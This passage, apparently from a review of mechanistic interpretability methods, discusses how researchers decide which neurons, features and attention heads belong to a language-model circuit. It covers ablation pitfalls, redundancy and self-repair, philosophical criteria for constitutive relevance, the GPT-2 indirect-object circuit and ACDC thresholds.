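| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Mean specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

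The same heads and blocks recur across examples, but under EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit hurts a task about as much as removing its own. By contrast, few neurons recur across examples, but removing a task's neurons hurts that task much more than removing another task's neurons does. Li and Subramani found the same difference when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

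The larger units lack specificity partly because the experiment removes so much of the model. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits found with EAP-IG share 17 units, of which 14 are MLP blocks. The model has only 28 MLP blocks, so removing any of the six circuits disables at least half of them, which would probably make the model fail at any task.

In a second experiment, Li and Subramani compared circuits in pairs and ablated only the units that were in one task's circuit but not the other's. For most tasks, ablating these units damaged the other tasks about as much as the units' own task, or more. Addition was the exception. The units exclusive to its circuit accounted for 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. So a circuit of blocks can contain units specific to a task, but a researcher cannot assume that it does. Many of its units may be more like the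 super weight in Llama-7B, which the model needs for almost everything.

This also weakens the common view that tasks with overlapping circuits share an algorithm. Merullo and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78 per cent of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. But Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions. That overlap is mostly in MLP blocks, so it is weaker evidence against conclusions drawn from shared heads.

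High reuse across examples doesn't show that a unit matters. On Boolean logic, the same blocks recurred, but removing them lowered accuracy only slightly more than removing randomly chosen units. Some of the models were only slightly better than guessing on this task, so they had little accuracy to lose.

The indirect-object task was an exception among the neuron circuits, because removing its circuit left accuracy unchanged. A follow-up with features in Gemma-2-2B suggests why. Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100 per cent. Removing each example's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by at least 12, making it more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary from example to example.

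A feature can therefore belong to the circuit for one prompt without belonging to the circuit for the task. The model may apply the same method to different names with different features, so low reuse of features doesn't necessarily mean it lacks a consistent method. A researcher has to say whether the behaviour is the answer to one prompt or performance on a whole set of prompts.

The scoring method also made a large difference, changing which units were in the circuit more than a change of task did. For heads and blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 0 means no units in common and 1 means identical circuits. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

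### Are circuits smaller in features or in neurons?

If features are the natural units of a model's computation, a behaviour should take fewer features than neurons to explain. Marks and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement by setting everything outside a circuit to its average activation and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, about 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. In Gemma-2-2B the corresponding numbers were about 500 and 50,000.

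Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute the comparison in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They ran a standard version of the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B and found that about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. In their experiments, neuron circuits were as small as feature circuits.

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "neuron". Marks and colleagues use it for any single coordinate of a vector inside the model, whether or not a nonlinear function produced it. In an MLP block, their neurons are the coordinates of the output, after multiplication by W₂. Arora and colleagues use the activations before that multiplication, which are neurons in the usual sense.

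The choice between activations and output coordinates as units matters because each neuron writes to many output coordinates. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 and writes to a stream of two numbers through the weights 0.6 and 0.8. It adds 3 to one number and 4 to the other, so a researcher who counts output coordinates needs two units to describe what one neuron did. In Llama 3.1 8B the stream has 4,096 coordinates, and a single neuron can write to all of them. When Arora and colleagues switched from outputs to activations, their circuits became about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which encourages the model to align what it represents with individual neurons, whereas nothing comparable happens to individual output coordinates.

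The rest of the gap came from the scoring method. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients, which average a unit's gradient over several points between its two activations. With that method, Arora and colleagues still needed somewhat more neurons than features. The difference disappeared when they used RelP, which computes one gradient through a version of the model with linear approximations in place of its nonlinear steps. They tested the resulting circuits on the original model, so the approximation affected which neurons they chose but not how they evaluated the circuits.

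Together, these results undermine the claim that agreement needs far more neurons than features, but they don't show that the two kinds of unit are equally useful. Crowdworkers who rated units from Pythia-70M for Marks and colleagues found features significantly easier to interpret than neurons. Those were neurons in the broad sense, though, so the ratings may not apply to the activations that Arora and colleagues used.

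Arora and colleagues also asked a Llama model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores, then picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and grouped them by concept, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. This is good evidence that single neurons can have a clear role. But the 23 were hand-picked, and Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

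One clear advantage of neurons is that they have no error term. Marks and colleagues warn that their error terms are too large and coarse for a fair comparison with neurons, and removing the ones in the residual stream severely disrupted the models. A circuit that depends on error terms looks smaller than it is, because each term counts as one node but can contain much unexplained information.

Li and Subramani's follow-up in Gemma-2-2B also compared features with neurons. The feature circuits had 226 members on average and the neuron circuits 2,242, and removing either kind had a similar effect on accuracy. Some of this tenfold difference in size came from the selection rule. They kept the top 10 per cent of all 239,616 neurons, but only the top 10 per cent of the features whose activation differed between an example and its contrast prompt, a pool of at most about 31,100. The units were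 close on the other two measures. Average reuse was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, and both were about equally specific to their tasks.

### Reporting the unit with the claim

A claim about circuit membership should name the unit as well as the behaviour. Knowing that an MLP block belongs to the addition circuit tells a reader little about the neurons inside it. Each MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons, and setting the block to zero removes all their contributions at once, so a drop in accuracy might be due to five of them or five thousand.

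A usable claim would be: "This MLP block contributes to two-digit addition at the last token, with other addition problems as the contrast and the log-probability of the correct answer as the metric." That is specific enough for another researcher to repeat the experiment. To find out whether a particular neuron in the block contributes, they would have to test the neuron itself.

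## Testing whether a unit contributes

The obvious way to test whether a unit contributes to a behaviour is to remove it and see whether the behaviour changes. But the behaviour may survive because another unit does the same job, or change because the removal put the network into a state that never occurs on real inputs. Biologists face the same difficulties when they ask which parts of an animal help it do something, and philosophers of science have tried to work out which combination of experiments would show whether a part contributes.

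### Changing the part and changing the whole

In 2007 Craver proposed a criterion he called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if a researcher can change the behaviour by changing what the part does, and can change what the part does by changing the behaviour. *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle* gives an example from research on spatial memory. Researchers put rats in familiar mazes and recorded activity in the hippocampus as the animals found their way. In other experiments they suppressed the hippocampus and measured the effect on the rats' navigation.

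Craver also said that a part can be left out if neither kind of change has any effect. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, explain that if only one kind has an effect, the criterion doesn't determine whether the part belongs. The half adder's neuron h1 is an example. Changing the input from 0, 0 to 1, 1 changes the carry and raises h1 from 0 to 2, but setting h1 to zero doesn't change the carry.

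Baumgartner and Casini (2025) point out in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that Craver was stricter in practice. Blood flow in the brain rises while a person performs a mental task, but Craver excluded it from the mechanism because preventing the rise would not stop the person from doing the task. By that reasoning, h1 is not part of the carry circuit.

Craver relied on James Woodward's theory of causation, in which a researcher shows that X affects Y by changing X in a way that affects Y only through X. The main objection, which Baumgartner and Gebharter argued in 2016, is that nobody can change a whole in a way that affects one of its parts only through the whole. The behaviour of the whole consists of what the parts do, so anything that changes the whole also changes some part directly.

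Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" in a prompt changes the model's answer only by changing one activation after another. The model's answering is not a separate event that then affects the attention heads. Romero, in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015), describes the problem as a conflict between Woodward's theory, Craver's criterion and the arguments that wholes and their parts cannot cause changes in one another.

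### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver, Glennan and Povich replaced the criterion with a test that avoids the objection, which they call matched interlevel experiments. They treat a behaviour as a process that runs from an input to an output, and look for the parts that lie causally between the two. The researcher then acts only on the input or on a part, never on the whole. In their main example, the behaviour is a roundworm backing away when someone touches its head, and the part is a touch-sensitive neuron. The test has four conditions, each with a counterpart in work on neural networks.

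| Condition | In the worm | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit the part while the input is present, and the output changes | Silence the neuron and touch the head. The worm fails to back away. | Run the prompt and ablate the unit. The score for the right answer changes. |
| Stimulate the part, and the output appears | Apply current to the neuron. The worm backs away. | Run a prompt that doesn't call for the answer, and patch in or raise the unit's activation. The model gives the answer. |
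| Present the input, and both the output and the part's activity appear | Touch the head and record from the neuron. It fires, and the worm backs away. | Run the prompt and record the unit. It becomes active, and the model gives the answer. |
| Keep the activity in these experiments of the same kind and in overlapping ranges | Stimulate the neuron only in ways that touch also does. | Use activations of the kinds and sizes that the unit has on real prompts. |

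The second condition covers steering as well as patching. In steering, a researcher adds a chosen vector to the model's activations while it runs, or sets a unit to a chosen strength.

Each experiment corrects for a weakness in the others. A researcher relying on observation alone would include h1 in the carry circuit, because h1 is active whenever the carry is 1, but inhibiting h1 makes no difference. A researcher relying on stimulation alone would include units that could produce the answer but normally don't. Suppose a neuron that is active only on recipes happens to raise the logit for "Rome". Forcing it on while the model reads about the Louvre may make the model answer "Rome", but the neuron is inactive on the Colosseum prompt and plays no part in the model's answer there.

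The matching condition prevents a researcher from combining results that don't belong together. Suppose touch makes the worm's neuron fire in bursts, but the experimenter stimulates it with a steady 80 pulses per second. Both count as "activation", but the stimulation experiment does not show what the bursts do. The amount of activation can also differ. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the neuron fire faster, but no amount of brushing will kill it, as extreme stimulation can.

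Craver and colleagues admit that the condition is vague. They have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind, or of how far the ranges must overlap. In a network, a researcher can easily check a unit's range by recording its activation on thousands of prompts. It is harder to check the kind of activity. The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and cars could have the same activation on a picture of either, and a researcher could not tell from the activation alone which one it was responding to.

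### How common ablations break the matching condition

Many of the replacement activations that researchers use in ablations violate the matching condition.

ReLU neurons and sparse autoencoder features are often inactive, so zero is an ordinary value for them, but an attention head's output may never come close to zero on the prompts under study.

Replacing an activation with its average is less drastic, but the average may be a value that never occurs. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives an example from Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. If the pairs (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are equally common, the average is (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which the network never produces. Random noise can have a similar effect, as in the indirect-object experiments where it changed which heads appeared to matter.

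Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a way to calculate how far an ablation moves a unit. They asked four language models, with seven to nine billion parameters each, whether a statement was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single detail. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for between 52.7 and 56.6 per cent of the preference for the right verdict. If a researcher sets such a neuron to the value v, the dose is

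λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the statement and on its partner, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the statement's. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes what distinguishes the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's activation.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. (These figures are invented.)

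| Activation set to | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 |

Setting this neuron to zero changes its signal on both statements instead of removing it. On the true statement, the signal now supports "false", twice as strongly as it normally does on a false statement. On the false statement, its support for the correct verdict doubles. A researcher who averaged the two results might conclude that the neuron does very little.

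The dataset average has a similar problem when the two activations are close together. If they are 4.2 and 3.8 and the dataset average is 5, the dose on the true statement is 5, or five times the normal signal, even though the neuron often has an activation of 5 on other statements. Sampling an activation from an unrelated prompt gives an arbitrary dose. A patch from a well-chosen contrast prompt comes closest to the matching condition, because its activation is natural and differs mainly in the property under study.

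Setting a unit to a value it normally takes can still produce a combination of activations that never occurs in the intact network. In the half adder, zero is a normal value for h1. But when both inputs are 1, setting h1 to zero while h2 remains active makes the sum digit −2, which the intact network never outputs. The matching condition doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to the unit the researcher manipulates.

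### What the test leaves undecided

According to Craver and colleagues, passing all four conditions is sufficient for a unit to be a member, but not necessary. They give two examples of components that their test can't confirm. A person's two kidneys both regulate the concentration of the blood, yet removing one may have no measurable effect because the other compensates. A bicycle needs its bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the pedal axle turns, but stimulating the bracket can't drive the bicycle, and pedalling doesn't change the bracket.

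Weights resemble the bracket. A weight stays the same throughout a run, so it can't become active in response to a prompt, although changing it may ruin the output. The test therefore suits activations better than weights. Baumgartner and Casini doubt that the bracket should count as a component, since gravity and road friction also affect the ride without responding to the pedals. A similar doubt applies to the super weight in Llama-7B, which seems necessary for every task. Whether to include such standing conditions is partly a choice, which the researcher should report.

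Baumgartner and Casini's more serious complaint is that the new test can never show that a part is not a component. Craver wanted to judge explanations by whether they include all the relevant parts and nothing else. If failing the test proves nothing, nobody can use it to criticise an explanation for including a part that contributes nothing.

They also argue that a part can pass without belonging. Their counterexample has a part, a second part that the input always turns on, and three possible background conditions:

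| Background | What turns the part on | What the output needs | Experiment that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The background itself | Both parts | Inhibition |
| 2 | Only direct stimulation | The first part | Stimulation |
| 3 | The input | The second part | Observation |

If a researcher happens to run each experiment in the background where it succeeds, the first part passes with matching values, even though the input doesn't affect the output through that part in any of the three backgrounds. In background 3, for example, the input turns the part on, but the part doesn't affect the output. An interpretability researcher could make this mistake by ablating a head on one set of prompts, steering it on another and recording it on a third. Using the same prompt template throughout is an easy precaution.

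### No De-Coupling and causal mediation

Baumgartner and Casini prefer their own No De-Coupling theory, which they first published in 2017. It turns the objection to mutual manipulability into a definition. Since nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts, they define the components as the parts that inevitably change with it. A part is a component if it belongs to some set of parts that meets four conditions:

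1. What the parts do takes place within the behaviour, in space and time.
2. Every cause of a change in the behaviour also changes at least one part in the set.
3. The set contains no part that it could lose and still meet condition 2.
4. Condition 2 continues to hold however many further causes researchers take into account.

If we consider only changes to the inputs and the two neurons, the set containing only h2 is enough for the carry digit, because none of these changes alters the carry without also changing h2. Adding h1 would break condition 3. A set with only h1 would break condition 2, because a researcher can change h2 and the carry while h1 stays the same. The theory therefore excludes h1 from the carry circuit, which was not possible with matched interlevel experiments. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that the theory includes both kidneys and excludes the bicycle's bracket.

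The theory is harder to apply to a language model. A researcher can write "Rome" directly into the residual stream after the last layer, which changes the answer without changing any head or neuron. If this counts as changing the behaviour, no set of heads and neurons meets condition 2. The researcher would have to define the behaviour as producing the answer from the prompt and rule out interventions that bypass this process.

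In *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, Şerban (2026) makes a different criticism, arguing that the matched experiments avoid the old objection only by reducing constitution to causal mediation, in which one thing affects another through a third. On this view, a sequence of causes in time replaces the relation between parts and wholes, leaving nothing for "constitution" to describe. In *Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments* (2020), Şerban and a co-author had argued that the No De-Coupling theory describes experiments on memory better than mutual manipulability does.

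An interpretability researcher can accept Şerban's conclusion and change very little in practice. Activation patching already measures mediation, because the change in output after a patch is what statisticians call an indirect effect. The researcher also doesn't need an experiment to establish that a head or neuron is part of the network, since that is usually obvious.

The conclusion is still a useful warning against treating a list of mediators as a full explanation. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) criticises many interpretability studies for seeming to equate explaining a mechanism with locating the components that affect a behaviour. Someone who knows only that h1 and h2 both affect the sum digit does not know that h1 counts the ones and h2 cancels the excess.

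Baumgartner and Casini's objection is more serious, because people who edit or audit models often need to know that nothing else is involved. Testing units in combination brings a researcher closer to ruling a unit out. Gemma-2-2B's 234 heads and MLP blocks form 27,261 pairs, which is a feasible number to test, and about 2.1 million groups of three, which would take a lot of compute. Its 239,616 neurons form almost 29 billion pairs. The No De-Coupling theory doesn't remove the difficulty either. Baumgartner and Casini say that a researcher can support ruling a part out only inductively, by searching for a long time for a set that includes it and not finding one. In practice, "we found no effect with these interventions on these prompts" is a safer claim than "this unit is not in the circuit".

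### Removing and restoring one of two units

Whether a researcher can detect a member of a circuit also depends on how it combines with the other members. Suppose two units, A and B, both have an activation of 1 on the original (clean) prompt and 0 on a corrupted version of it. A later unit could combine them through an OR gate, which gives 1 if at least one is active, an AND gate, which gives 1 only if both are, or a sum. The researcher can remove A from the clean run by giving it its corrupted value, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, or restore A in the corrupted run by giving it its clean value, which they call denoising.

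| | Clean run | Clean run, A removed | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, A restored | Which test finds A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Restoring only |
| AND gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Removing only |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Both |

The results for B are the same. A researcher who only removes units misses both members of the OR gate, and one who only restores them misses both members of the AND gate. The half adder's h2 is an AND gate.

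Matched interlevel experiments require success with both inhibition and stimulation, so they confirm only the units in the sum. Mueller recommends a looser rule, which includes a unit if removing it harms the behaviour or if injecting it produces the behaviour. This rule admits the units in all three cases, but on its own it would also admit the recipe neuron that happens to raise "Rome". A sensible compromise is to accept success with either intervention, but also require that the unit is active during the task and that the injected activation is one it has on real prompts.

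Even this rule can fail with three units. Suppose the output is 1 if at least two of them are active, and 0 otherwise. Removing one from the clean run leaves two active, so the output stays at 1. Restoring one in the corrupted run leaves the other two off, so the output stays at 0. The researcher can't detect any of the three units with either experiment, and so has to manipulate two at once.

Mueller's argument starts from the OR gate, a case philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken even if only one of them had thrown. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to break. Most interpretability experiments rely on this definition of a cause.

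Mueller argues that a redundant unit's effect can be too small to notice, even if the unit should have some effect because activations vary by degree. Suppose a later unit's activation is close to 0.05 when neither of two neurons is active, 0.95 when one is, and 1 when both are. Removing one neuron when both are active lowers the activation by only 0.05, while restoring one when neither is active raises it by 0.9. Researchers usually keep only units whose effect exceeds some threshold, and an ablation study with a threshold of 0.1 would discard both neurons.

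Keeping the search manageable can mean missing a few units, and Mueller argues that these omissions may not be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation studies will systematically understate the role of the more redundantly stored information.

How often this happens is uncertain. Many attention heads in trained models can be switched off with little effect on performance, and Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe them as apparently "redundant or superfluous". Whether a head is redundant or superfluous matters greatly for membership, but removing one head at a time can't show which it is. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet found groups of components in a large language model that overdetermine an effect in the strict sense. When several components contribute to the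 same effect, their contributions usually add up, as in the sum, so removing any one of them has a detectable effect.

### When other units make up for the loss

Compensation, by contrast, is well documented. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training and might be expected to encourage backups. They estimated the compensation at 70 per cent, so a layer that contributes 10 to a score would seem to contribute only 3.

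A backup unit may do nothing until the main unit fails, a situation philosophers call preemption. Kidneys are only a loose analogy, because both normally work and a researcher could observe either one doing its job. Suppose the main unit adds 10 to the score and keeps the backup at zero, and the backup adds 7 once the main unit is gone. Removing the main unit lowers the score from 10 to 7. Removing the backup has no effect, and neither does restoring its clean-run value in a corrupted run, because that value is zero. The researcher has to remove the main unit first and then test the backup, as others did to find the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit.

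Such a backup also fails the observation condition, since it is inactive while the undamaged model does the task. That is a reason to leave it out of an account of how the model normally behaves, but someone who intends to edit the model still needs to know about it.

Later work has questioned whether units like this really switch on. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the most systematic earlier study, by Rushing and Nanda, concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues propose a single explanation, which is that the compensating units oppose the main unit all the time and ablating the main unit merely releases the opposition.

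When one unit is removed, a second unit that stops subtracting from the score can look like it is repairing the damage. Suppose the main unit adds 10 to the score and the second unit subtracts 4 in response, for a total of 6. Removing the main unit also ends the subtraction, so the score falls to 0. The loss is 6, although the main unit was contributing 10. The difference of 4 comes from the end of the subtraction, but it could be mistaken for another unit adding 4 to compensate.

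To test the idea, Ahmad and colleagues changed the dose λ of the main neurons and measured what each later unit r contributed to the verdict. If r switched on only when the signal disappeared, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. They found that it follows a nearly straight line:

E_r = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is what the unit contributes independently of the main neurons, and γ_r is how strongly it responds to them. A unit with a negative γ_r is a counterweight, which pushes against the main neurons. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions were typically off by about 9 per cent of the range of the unit's contribution.

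Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. One neuron in the Qwen model initially lowered the score by 5.7, but raised it by 8.7 once the researchers had weakened the main signal and then pushed it far past reversal. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

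This is fairly strong evidence that these particular units respond gradually, but weaker evidence about self-repair in general. Most of the results come from a single true-or-false task, and the researchers picked the units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They also acknowledge that testing a few doses within a narrow range can't rule out every other smooth curve.

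If they are right, many compensating units affect the behaviour even in the undamaged model, and an ordinary ablation can detect them. Removing a unit that opposes the behaviour raises the score, so a researcher who keeps only the units whose removal lowers the score will discard it. Ablation will still miss some compensating units. For example, if own_r is 4 and γ_r is −4, the unit contributes nothing at the normal dose of 1, and its role appears only when the main signal changes.

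### Units that affect only other units

A unit can also influence a member of the circuit without measurably affecting the output. Mueller illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. In a network, a unit might activate one neuron that raises the answer's logit by 3 and another that lowers it by 3. Removing the unit would change both neurons' activations but leave the logit unchanged.

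To find such units, a researcher can measure effects on another unit instead of on the output. Marks and colleagues traced how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists and found a circuit that included a layer 3 feature promoting the next item in a sequence. Nothing in the circuit fed into that feature, so it was unclear how the model computed it. Mueller reran the method with the feature's own activation as the metric and found features that detect particular numbers in layer 0, lists of numbers in layer 1, and increasing sequences in layer 2.

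Experiments like this relate one part to another rather than to the whole. Aizawa (2025), in *Manipulationist New Mechanism*, objects that matched interlevel experiments don't include these part-to-part experiments, although scientists use both kinds together.

Mueller recommends keeping some units that affect only other members of the circuit, especially when the aim is to predict a model's behavior on new inputs. For editing or pruning, the units that directly affect the output may be enough. Keeping every unit that influences a member would soon make the circuit unreadable. The Pythia experiment also turned up features that respond to numbers inside citations, probably because the test texts contained many of them.

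## Deciding where the circuit ends

Experiments on a real network rarely give an effect of exactly zero. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and if a researcher patches them one at a time, many will probably change the score a little. A circuit that included all these heads would not explain much. The researcher therefore has to decide how much a unit must contribute to belong to the circuit, and then check whether the chosen units together account for the behaviour.

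### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed three criteria for that check. Let F(C) be the average score on the behaviour with everything outside the circuit C ablated, and F(M) the score of the whole model. C∖K is the circuit without the units in the set K.

1. Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The circuit alone scores about the same as the model.
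2. Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C. The circuit and the model still score about the same after the researcher removes the same members from both.
3. Minimality: for each member v, there is some set K of other members for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Each member matters, at least once certain others are gone.

An invented model has four units, A, B, N and U. A and B both support the right answer, and the score rises by 4 if at least one of them is present. N lowers the score by 1, and U does nothing. The whole model scores 3.

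| Circuit | Score | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Largest effect of its least important member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| A, N | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| A, B, N | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B, N, U | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit of A and N is perfectly faithful, but it leaves out B. If the researcher removes A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's score drops to −1, while the model still scores 3 because B supports the answer. The circuit of A, B and N also scores 3 without A. Because removing A alone doesn't change this circuit's score, the minimality criterion allows the researcher to remove other members first. Once B is gone, removing A lowers the score by 4. Removing U never changes the score, so the circuit with all four units fails minimality.

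### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang's team developed these criteria for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". They generated sentences from 15 templates and used the recipient's logit minus the giver's as the score. Across 100,000 sentences, the model averaged 3.56 and gave the recipient the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. To ablate a head, they replaced its activation with its average over sentences from the same template that mention three different names. This removes information about who the people are and which name occurs twice, but keeps the grammar.

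They searched backwards from the output. To find heads that affect the logits directly, they used path patching, which changes what one head sends along a chosen route while the other attention heads keep their original activations. They then looked for the heads that influence those heads, and repeated the process. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

- Duplicate token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already occurred.
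- Previous token heads and induction heads detect the repetition by another route, using the two-step mechanism that continues "Marie" with "Curie" in other texts.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the last position, where it makes the name movers attend less to "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.
- Negative name mover heads also attend to names, but lower their logits.
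- Backup name mover heads take over if a researcher ablates the name movers.

The table lists the members by layer. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and both numbers count from zero.

| Layer | Members of the circuit | Heads outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, 0.10 (duplicate token) | 10 |
| 1 | None | 12 |
| 2 | 2.2 (previous token) | 11 |
| 3 | 3.0 (duplicate token) | 11 |
| 4 | 4.11 (previous token) | 11 |
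| 5 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 (induction) | 9 |
| 6 | 6.9 (induction) | 11 |
| 7 | 7.3, 7.9 (S-inhibition) | 10 |
| 8 | 8.6, 8.10 (S-inhibition) | 10 |
| 9 | 9.6, 9.9 (name mover); 9.0, 9.7 (backup) | 8 |
| 10 | 10.0 (name mover); 10.7 (negative); 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 (backup) | 6 |
| 11 | 11.10 (negative); 11.2, 11.9 (backup) | 9 |

In eleven of the twelve layers, some heads belong to the circuit and others don't, although all the heads are the same size. Half of the heads in layer 10 are in the circuit, and these six heads do three different jobs.

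This boundary applies only to attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running throughout, even though ablating all those after the first layer reduced the score to −1.1. So the 26 heads depend heavily on units outside the search.

### How the circuit scored

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, which means that the circuit retained 87 per cent of the model's score.

Completeness was harder to test, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang's team first removed random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit's score stayed close to the model's. They then built sets one head at a time to make the gap between the two scores as large as possible. The gaps reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's original score. One of the sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Because the sets mix classes like this, it is hard to tell from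 them what the circuit is missing.

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, some of them narrowly. With the name movers and negative heads removed, the score was 0.45. Also removing either backup head 9.0 or backup head 11.9 lowered it to 0.41, a change of about 1 per cent of the model's original score. The test is lenient because the researcher can choose which other heads to remove first, using whichever set makes the tested head look most important.

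Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and three others. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit, so a researcher going by faithfulness alone would choose the circuit missing half of the heads. One likely reason for the small gap is that leaving out negative heads raises the score, which can offset the loss from leaving out helpful ones. The simpler circuit did worse on completeness, where even tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads showed large gaps. But the head-by-head search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

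### Backup heads and negative heads

When Wang's team removed all three name movers at once, the score fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model to see which heads had taken over. No clear line separated backup heads from the rest, so they kept the eight heads that had an effect above 2 per cent and did not already belong to another class. They call this choice arbitrary and report that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. Of the eight, four closely resemble name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two attend mainly to the giver's name.

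Whether backup heads belong depends on how much of the completeness criterion a researcher accepts. Completeness requires the circuit to match the model even after the name movers are removed, and the circuit can't do that without the backups. A researcher who only wants to describe the intact model could drop this requirement by allowing only the empty set for K. Completeness would then be the same as faithfulness, and the researcher could overlook B in the four-unit example, even if B is fully active on every prompt. A better solution is to run the completeness test, record whether each unit it reveals is active in the intact model, and list the inactive ones separately as backups.

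Negative heads are easier to classify. Faithfulness uses the absolute difference between the circuit's score and the model's, so a circuit that outperforms the model is also unfaithful. In one of the minimality tests, the circuit without head 11.10 scored 3.13. Removing the other negative head, 10.7, raised this to 4.07, above the model's 3.56. An explanation of the model's actual score therefore has to include both heads. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, so that it is less confident when wrong.

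### How ACDC's threshold sets the size of a circuit

Mapping the indirect-object circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with the ACDC algorithm, which removes edges from the graph:

1. Start with the whole graph and choose a threshold, τ.
2. Go through the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
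3. At each node, take one incoming edge at a time and replace what it carries with its value on a contrast prompt.
4. If this moves the predictions away from the model's by less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

The distance between predictions is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if they are identical:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log( P(t) / Q(t) )

Here P(t) is the probability that the model gives to token t, Q(t) is the probability that the reduced graph gives to it, and the sum runs over all tokens. If G is the whole graph, H is what remains of it and e is the edge under test, ACDC deletes e when

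D(G‖H∖e) − D(G‖H) < τ

An edge stays in the circuit only if it improves the match by at least the threshold τ. Nothing in the model determines the right value of τ. Conmy and colleagues tried several values on a four-layer model that fills in variable names in the documentation of Python functions.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the model | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
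| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Circuit proposed by earlier researchers | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

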